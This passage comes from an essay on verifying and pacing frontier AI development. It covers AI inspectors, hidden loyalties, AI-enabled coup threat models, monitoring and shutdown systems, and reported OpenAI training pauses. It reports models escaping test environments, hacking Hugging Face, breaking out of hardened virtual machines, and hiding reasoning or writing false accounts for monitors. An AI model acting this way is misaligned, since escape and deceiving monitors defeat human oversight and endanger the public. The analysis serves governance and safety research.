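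Independent bodies have the least to gain from a false report, but they usually see only what a company lets them see. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a treaty could not depend on an inspected party's willingness to leave a review alone. METR expects better terms in future.

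A company can also decline to take part. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, even though AISI has government backing. A law could make testing compulsory in Britain, but it would not lead China to see a British government institute as neutral.

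The best builder depends on who has to believe the system's results. For domestic regulation, a regulator could commission an AI inspector from a company it would not inspect, and have an independent body test it with access guaranteed by law. Between the United States and China, joint construction is the most promising arrangement because only then can each side do its own search for disloyalty in the system. Both arrangements would need to borrow engineers from frontier companies, and both would leave open what the system's operators could do with it.

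### Greenlighting exposes secrets

Operators would have the most influence if the system also decided when development could continue. Approving further development requires more information than checking that a data centre obeys a limit. To judge whether a new model will be safe, a regulator may have to know how the developer plans to train it, which is often what the developer most wants to hide.

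A national regulator can employ neutral staff, but hostile states may find nobody both sides consider neutral. A leak would help any secret project the rival was running. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, the rate Carlsmith uses, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to catch up. If a leaked method immediately doubled the project's efficiency, it would need only about 19 months, so each greenlighting decision could shorten the pause.

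Carlsmith considers several options, each with a drawback. The parties could share their methods openly, but the leading country would give up its lead, even if the agreement later collapsed. They could agree to stop with no procedure for starting again, which would be simpler but less attractive to sign. Or one coalition could impose restraint on everyone else. It would not need to show its rivals any safety cases, but it would have to be powerful enough to force them to obey.

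A confidential AI inspector could be a better option. It would read the safety case and report only whether to approve it. But it would be judging an AI that nobody had yet built, so people would have few known cases on which to test the inspector.

Hidden loyalties are more dangerous in a system that approves projects than in one that only inspects them. A biased inspector could approve one country's projects slightly more readily than another's, and each refusal would look like sensible caution. Over several rounds, the favoured country would gain a lead without breaking any rule. The losing side could ask for reasons, but detailed reasons might reveal the secrets the inspector was supposed to protect.

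### Control over the brakes

Carlsmith's most prominent worry about restraint doing more harm than good is that it could concentrate power. Domestic regulation worries him less because the regulator need not own a powerful AI. Between states there is no neutral third party, so it is harder to keep the regulator separate from the developer. Governments may end up putting all frontier development into one shared project, or letting one dominant country both develop and regulate the technology. The resulting organisation must also be strong enough to overcome the commercial and military pressure to continue, and it could use that power for many other purposes.

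Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI weakens this protection because leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A few officials could also keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power over everyone else.

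Restraint could make some of these routes easier. If a pause stopped everyone except one approved project from developing stronger AI, the head of that project would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. An inspector secretly loyal to its director could ignore the director's training runs while exposing everyone else's. If the same organisation could switch off chips remotely, it could also disable its opponents' computers. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could even help people plan a coup, since the privacy that protects trade secrets would also hide their plans.

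But an unrestrained race has similar dangers, because the winner might gain overwhelming military power with no treaty to limit it. Carlsmith notes that a slowdown could give societies time to adapt their checks and balances, and that governments with no fear of misaligned AI might still want restraint to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. Particular designs should therefore be compared with the race they would replace. A system that reads records and sends a short report gives its operators far less power than one that also trains frontier models and shuts down data centres. Keeping these functions under separate control is probably the most useful protection, and it is easiest to do before anyone has combined them.

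### How well the remedies work

Publishing an inspector's code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) would let every party examine what it was relying on. It would prove that both sides were running the same system and expose crude tampering with the software. It would be less useful against a hidden loyalty, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that people cannot simply read. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the parties should disclose the complete training data too. Openness would also let a cheat practise evading the inspector on a private copy. The parties could limit this by sharing the model only with both governments' technical teams, but each government would still have a copy.

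Each side could instead run its own model on the same data. An American model and a Chinese model would both process an American data centre's records inside sealed hardware and answer the agreed questions. Beijing could believe the Chinese model if it found no violation, since China would have no reason to build a model that protects an American project, and could believe the American model if it reported a violation, since the United States would have no reason to build one that invents them. If only the Chinese model reported a violation, the results would be much less informative, because biased models would produce the same disagreement.

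Honest models would also disagree at times. Suppose that both check 20 data centres every month and that each wrongly accuses 2% of honest sites. If their errors were independent, they would disagree about nine times a year, which is few enough for people to investigate, and would make the same false accusation only about once in ten years. The errors would be less independent if both sides had adapted the same published model, so the two sides should start from different models. Davidson and colleagues similarly urge governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

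This arrangement removes much of the need to certify a single neutral model, and it is the strongest of the technical remedies. However, it would give a rival's model access to a country's most valuable secrets, which the model might covertly leak through its answers. The parties would therefore have to limit those answers strictly and trust the hardware that contained the model. The arrangement is also much less suitable for greenlighting, because each model could produce plausible reasons to refuse the other side's projects.

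Splitting authority among several institutions makes it harder for one person to misuse the system. Suppose five bodies hold keys to a mechanism for shutting down chips, and each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would abuse it. If any of them could act alone, the chance of abuse would be about 41%. Requiring three keys would reduce it to about 0.9%. Requiring all five would make abuse almost impossible, but would leave a 41% chance that a captured body could block a legitimate shutdown. A majority rule is therefore better than unanimity in this example.

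The calculation assumes that the bodies are independent, which may be hard to arrange. Five committees that relied on the same model for advice could all make the same mistake, and a hidden loyalty in that model would affect every vote. Splitting authority between people achieves little unless they also have separate sources of information.

Carlsmith also suggests sunset clauses, which make powers expire unless the parties renew them. These could keep an emergency agency from becoming permanent, but frequent renewals could end a useful pause by accident. If each annual renewal had a 90% chance of success, a pause would have only about a 66% chance of lasting five years. Both sides might also prepare to race as each renewal date approached.

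Governments could avoid some of this by setting the AI inspector to expire before the limits on development do. If they failed to renew it, human inspectors would take over and the limits would stay in force. Regular expiry dates would also make the parties retest the model as methods of deception improved. But a written date would not stop a ruler who had already gained control of the system. Sealed hardware that stopped working unless both governments supplied new keys would be harder to ignore.

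If people had to decide on every accusation, an AI error could not lead directly to a penalty. This requirement fits well with what American and Chinese officials have said about human control, though the American statement concerned only military decisions. But officials on the accused side could read the evidence and would want to reject it, while officials on the other side would not be allowed to see it. As a compromise, human inspectors could examine only the records in dispute, so the accused country would reveal a few documents each time instead of opening its whole laboratory to inspection.

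Reviewing accusations helps protect the innocent, but an inspector loyal to a cheat would make no accusations, so people would also have to recheck some of the reports of no violation. If they rechecked a random 5% of these and always caught any violation, a cheat whose site was falsely cleared every month would have about a 46% chance of being exposed within a year and a 71% chance within two. A higher rate would expose the cheat sooner but reveal more secrets, so the governments would have to agree on the rate in advance.

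## Whether restraint and the tools for it can be built up in stages

Most of these safeguards are designed on the assumption that the first AI inspector will have flaws and that the parties will later replace it with a better one. The main reply to the bootstrapping problem is that restraint as a whole can develop in a similar way. Weak tools, such as human inspectors with an AI that reads logs, can support a modest slowdown, which gives engineers time to build better tools for a stricter one, so no tool has to be as capable as the AI it helps restrain.

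The reply works only if each slowdown lasts until the next tools are ready. It also faces an objection that Leahy and colleagues (2024), quoted by Carlsmith, raise against plans to align AI step by step with the help of AI. They say such plans make "an ordering error", because people have to solve alignment before they can safely use AI to solve it. This problem is serious when nobody can check the AI's work. It is less serious in the early stages of restraint, because an inspector can open a flagged record and see whether it shows a violation, whatever the AI's motives. People would still have to recheck some of the records the AI did not flag.

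### Carlsmith's sweet spot

A staged plan should probably try to spend most of its time in Carlsmith's sweet spot, which has two conditions. Frontier AI must be capable enough to radically improve the three security factors, if people can get it to use its abilities for this. It must also have no way of disempowering humanity that has more than a trivial chance of success, given the precautions people have taken.

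The sweet spot for restraint is roughly the range of capability between S, the level needed to support restraint, and D, the level needed to disempower humanity. F, the level needed to automate frontier AI research, may fall within this range. Carlsmith considers the sweet spot much scarier than earlier periods because AI in this range can probably drive rapid AI progress if developers use it that way, and working precautions may be all that prevents it from taking over.

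He describes a strategy with five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it by strengthening the precautions.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI to use the abilities that are useful for safety.
4. Do a huge amount of safety work with it.
5. Hope that the situation is much better afterwards.

The bootstrapping problem reappears in the second step, because staying in the sweet spot takes restraint, but AI does not build better tools for restraint until the fourth step. A staged plan avoids this circularity by relying at first on human inspectors, chip counts and existing AI. The fourth step also requires developers to give safety work a large share of their compute, which they may not want to do.

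Carlsmith has three doubts about whether people can benefit from a sweet spot, where AI is useful enough to help but not yet able to take over. One is that the sweet spot may not exist, because AI that useful might already be able to take over. This is a much greater worry for an AI that attacks rival laboratories than for one that compares chip records.

AI may also pass through the sweet spot too quickly. That depends on how wide the spot is, how fast AI is advancing, and how well people can slow it down. A range that would take 18 months to cross at today's speed would take six months if AI tripled the pace. Restraint can do more about this doubt than about the other two.

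Finally, people may be unable to use the AI well, either because they cannot judge its safety work or because it sabotages that work while readily helping with capabilities research. Carlsmith, crediting Catherine Brewer, also mentions the worry that it may be hard to tell when AI is in the sweet spot, so developers could pass through it while still debating whether they had reached it.

### Using restraint early or saving it

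If governments and companies will tolerate only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith sees a case for saving it for the sweet spot, when AI can make the most of the extra time. An earlier pause would mostly give human researchers more time. But he finds no decisive argument for waiting, and he thinks early restraint could make later restraint easier. People would practice building coalitions, set up the necessary institutions, and come to see policies that once seemed impossible as realistic.

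Suppose that governments will accept 12 months of restraint in total, and that a month of restraint in the sweet spot is worth three months now. If they save all 12 and have a 60% chance of using them, the expected value is 12 × 3 × 0.6, or 21.6 of today's months. If they use three months now, they get the value of those three for certain, plus 27 times the chance of using the remaining nine. Using three months early is therefore better if the practice raises that chance from 60% to at least 69%. If the chance were only one in three, a month used now would be worth as much as a month saved, even if nobody learned anything from the practice.

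The case for saving restraint therefore depends on whether the promise to use it later will be kept. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives two reasons for doubt. A government may change its mind, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone accepts that it has reached the agreed one. However, early pacing also has drawbacks. It mostly lengthens the approach to the dangerous period and does less to lengthen the period itself. It could also reduce the American lead over China. But if China can steal American models, racing ahead may only give it better ones to steal, and a slower pace would allow time to improve security.

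### A worked timeline

Suppose AI reaches S at month 0 and would reach F at month 12. Engineers need nine months to build an inspection system, and governments then take another 12 months to accept it. The system comes into use at month 21, nine months after AI starts to automate frontier research.

Now suppose human inspectors start work at month 9 and slow progress to a third of full speed. The last three months of progress before F then take nine months, so AI reaches F at month 18, still three months before the system is in use.

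If work on the system also starts six months sooner, it is ready at month 15, three months before F.

| Plan | Inspection system in use | AI reaches F |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, tools started at month 0 | Month 21 | Month 12 |
| Human inspection from month 9 | Month 21 | Month 18 |
| Tools started six months sooner | Month 15 | Month 12 |
| Both | Month 15 | Month 18 |

Neither measure is enough alone. Starting sooner means working before any AI is good enough to be the inspector, but much of the work doesn't require one that good. Engineers can build secure hardware and collect realistic records with planted violations, using an older model in place of the eventual inspector. Negotiators can settle who will have access to what. By the earlier break-even calculation, this work is worthwhile even with a small chance of success, because it adapts existing models and hardly speeds up the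 race.

The new system then has to support the next stage. At month 15, AI is one month of full-speed progress away from F. If the system lets governments cut progress to a tenth of full speed, the remaining progress takes ten months, and AI reaches F at month 25 instead of month 18.

The example also shows that delay in adoption can matter as much as capability. Even if an AI could build the inspection system instantly, governments would take a year to accept it. Without a slowdown, the system would therefore come into use only at month 12, just as AI reached F. If building took the original nine months but governments accepted the system in two, it would be in use at month 11.

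Human inspectors also do more good the earlier they start. In this example, starting a month earlier delays F by two more months. If they started at month 7, AI would reach F at month 22, so the inspection system would be ready a month before F even if work on it didn't start early. However, human inspectors need acceptance too, and a developer outside the agreement would still reach F at month 12.

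### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked for an early start of this kind in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world lacks such tools and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

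*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list, with 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The number had reached 1,324 when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) described the letter on August 2. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. An early count, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Zvi noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its absence would be a serious gap in any agreement between companies.

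Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic connected the letter to its research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help the government, other laboratories and open-source developers create the means to do so.

The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted only the option of a pause. The letter also sets no capability limit or date, and does not mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Zvi quotes, accused it of playing down the danger. He doubted that better security and oversight would help once AI was rapidly improving itself.

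Zvi thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories, and he was probably right. But people who agree that brakes should exist may still disagree about when to use them, and that disagreement could take up much of the time saved by preparing early.

Companies can also support restraint while making it harder. Willison points out that OpenAI signed another letter, organised by Microsoft, defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall these models after their release, so every model already published would remain available during any later slowdown.

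### Proposals for pacing American companies

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, proposed four ways for the US government to pace its own companies. It would mostly introduce them in order of difficulty, though it would choose only one of the middle two:

- A temporary pause in making frontier models more capable. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers.
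- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for running models for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish nearly all of the safety work. If they secretly used that share to improve capabilities, they would pay the whole cost and share the results with competitors.
- A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
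- A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

The first three options need auditors who can see how companies use their compute and models. AI could assist the auditors, but the proposal does not depend on it. The group thinks the government could already start to pace American companies with little preparation. The letter's claim that the tools are missing is about pacing the whole frontier, not just American companies. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

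The two middle options gain time at different stages. A fixed limit on research compute gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, which the group considers the wrong stage. The nine-month rule slows progress more as AI becomes more capable, and most if AI research would otherwise speed up sharply. Under this rule, the public would also usually get a model before its developer could use it for AI research, so an inspection project could work with a model at least as good as the ones used for that research.

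The group says the risk limit would be the best option if assessors could apply it well, because it would restrain developers only when their work was dangerous. But a limit of 1% per month is very high. If three companies each took that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. If a slowdown stretched the same period to 30 months, the combined risk would rise to about 60%. Regulators would therefore have to set a lower monthly limit for a longer period, or the slowdown could increase the total risk. The estimates would also depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse.

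The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start around the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all want moderate trials immediately. They suggest starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%, and choosing auditors and agreeing on their access in advance.

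### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI already has some experience with pausing training. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

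The second stop ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

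In November, OpenAI introduced a better way to stop the models running in its research. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these models and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. The models also stop if the system itself fails.

People may now be the slowest part of the process. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Carrying out the pause takes about one-fiftieth of that time.

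This is a small restraint-support system in daily use. AI does the monitoring, people make the decision, and fairly simple software enforces it. The company estimated that monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitors. A rich company can afford that, but any competitor that doesn't monitor gains an advantage, which is a good reason to make monitoring compulsory.

The experience also gives some support to premise 2, that the helper has to be near the frontier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to test the new barriers. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. An older model might have missed some of these. Reading chip records may never need a frontier model, but testing the barriers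 around one probably does, so a staged plan has to update the models it uses for that testing as the frontier advances.

The pauses were short, and the company itself decided when to end them. In September it began to argue for more formal checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This resembles greenlighting, but it offers outsiders little assurance if the company judges its own safety case.

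OpenAI also kept its larger aims. On September 21, the day after the second pause began, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards and listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Building one would mean reaching F on purpose. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

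### A first stage or a closing window

The most worrying evidence about how much time remains comes from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

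Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and losing control of a model in a test is very different from being unable to stop it from taking over. But the report bears on two of Carlsmith's doubts. The sweet spot requires precautions that work, and the sources describe precautions that are falling behind. The sweet spot also requires people to get honest work out of AI, which is much harder if the AI invents reasons to satisfy its monitors.

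The companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This could protect the public from misuse, but it would have nearly the opposite effect to the nine-month rule, because developers could use their best models to speed up AI research while outside inspectors had to work with weaker ones. The frontier could then reach F before outsiders knew it was close.

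A first stage is under way within companies. OpenAI has stopped work twice and resumed each time with stronger controls. There is much less evidence of progress between companies or between states. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete proposals for pacing "soon". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump agreed with Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

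If the 21 months in the timeline are realistic, an inspection system that engineers started in December 2026 would come into use in September 2028. That is too late for the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median dates for automated software engineering, but well before the latest. Twelve of the 21 months are for winning acceptance, and governments could start on that now by choosing inspectors and agreeing on what the inspectors may see.
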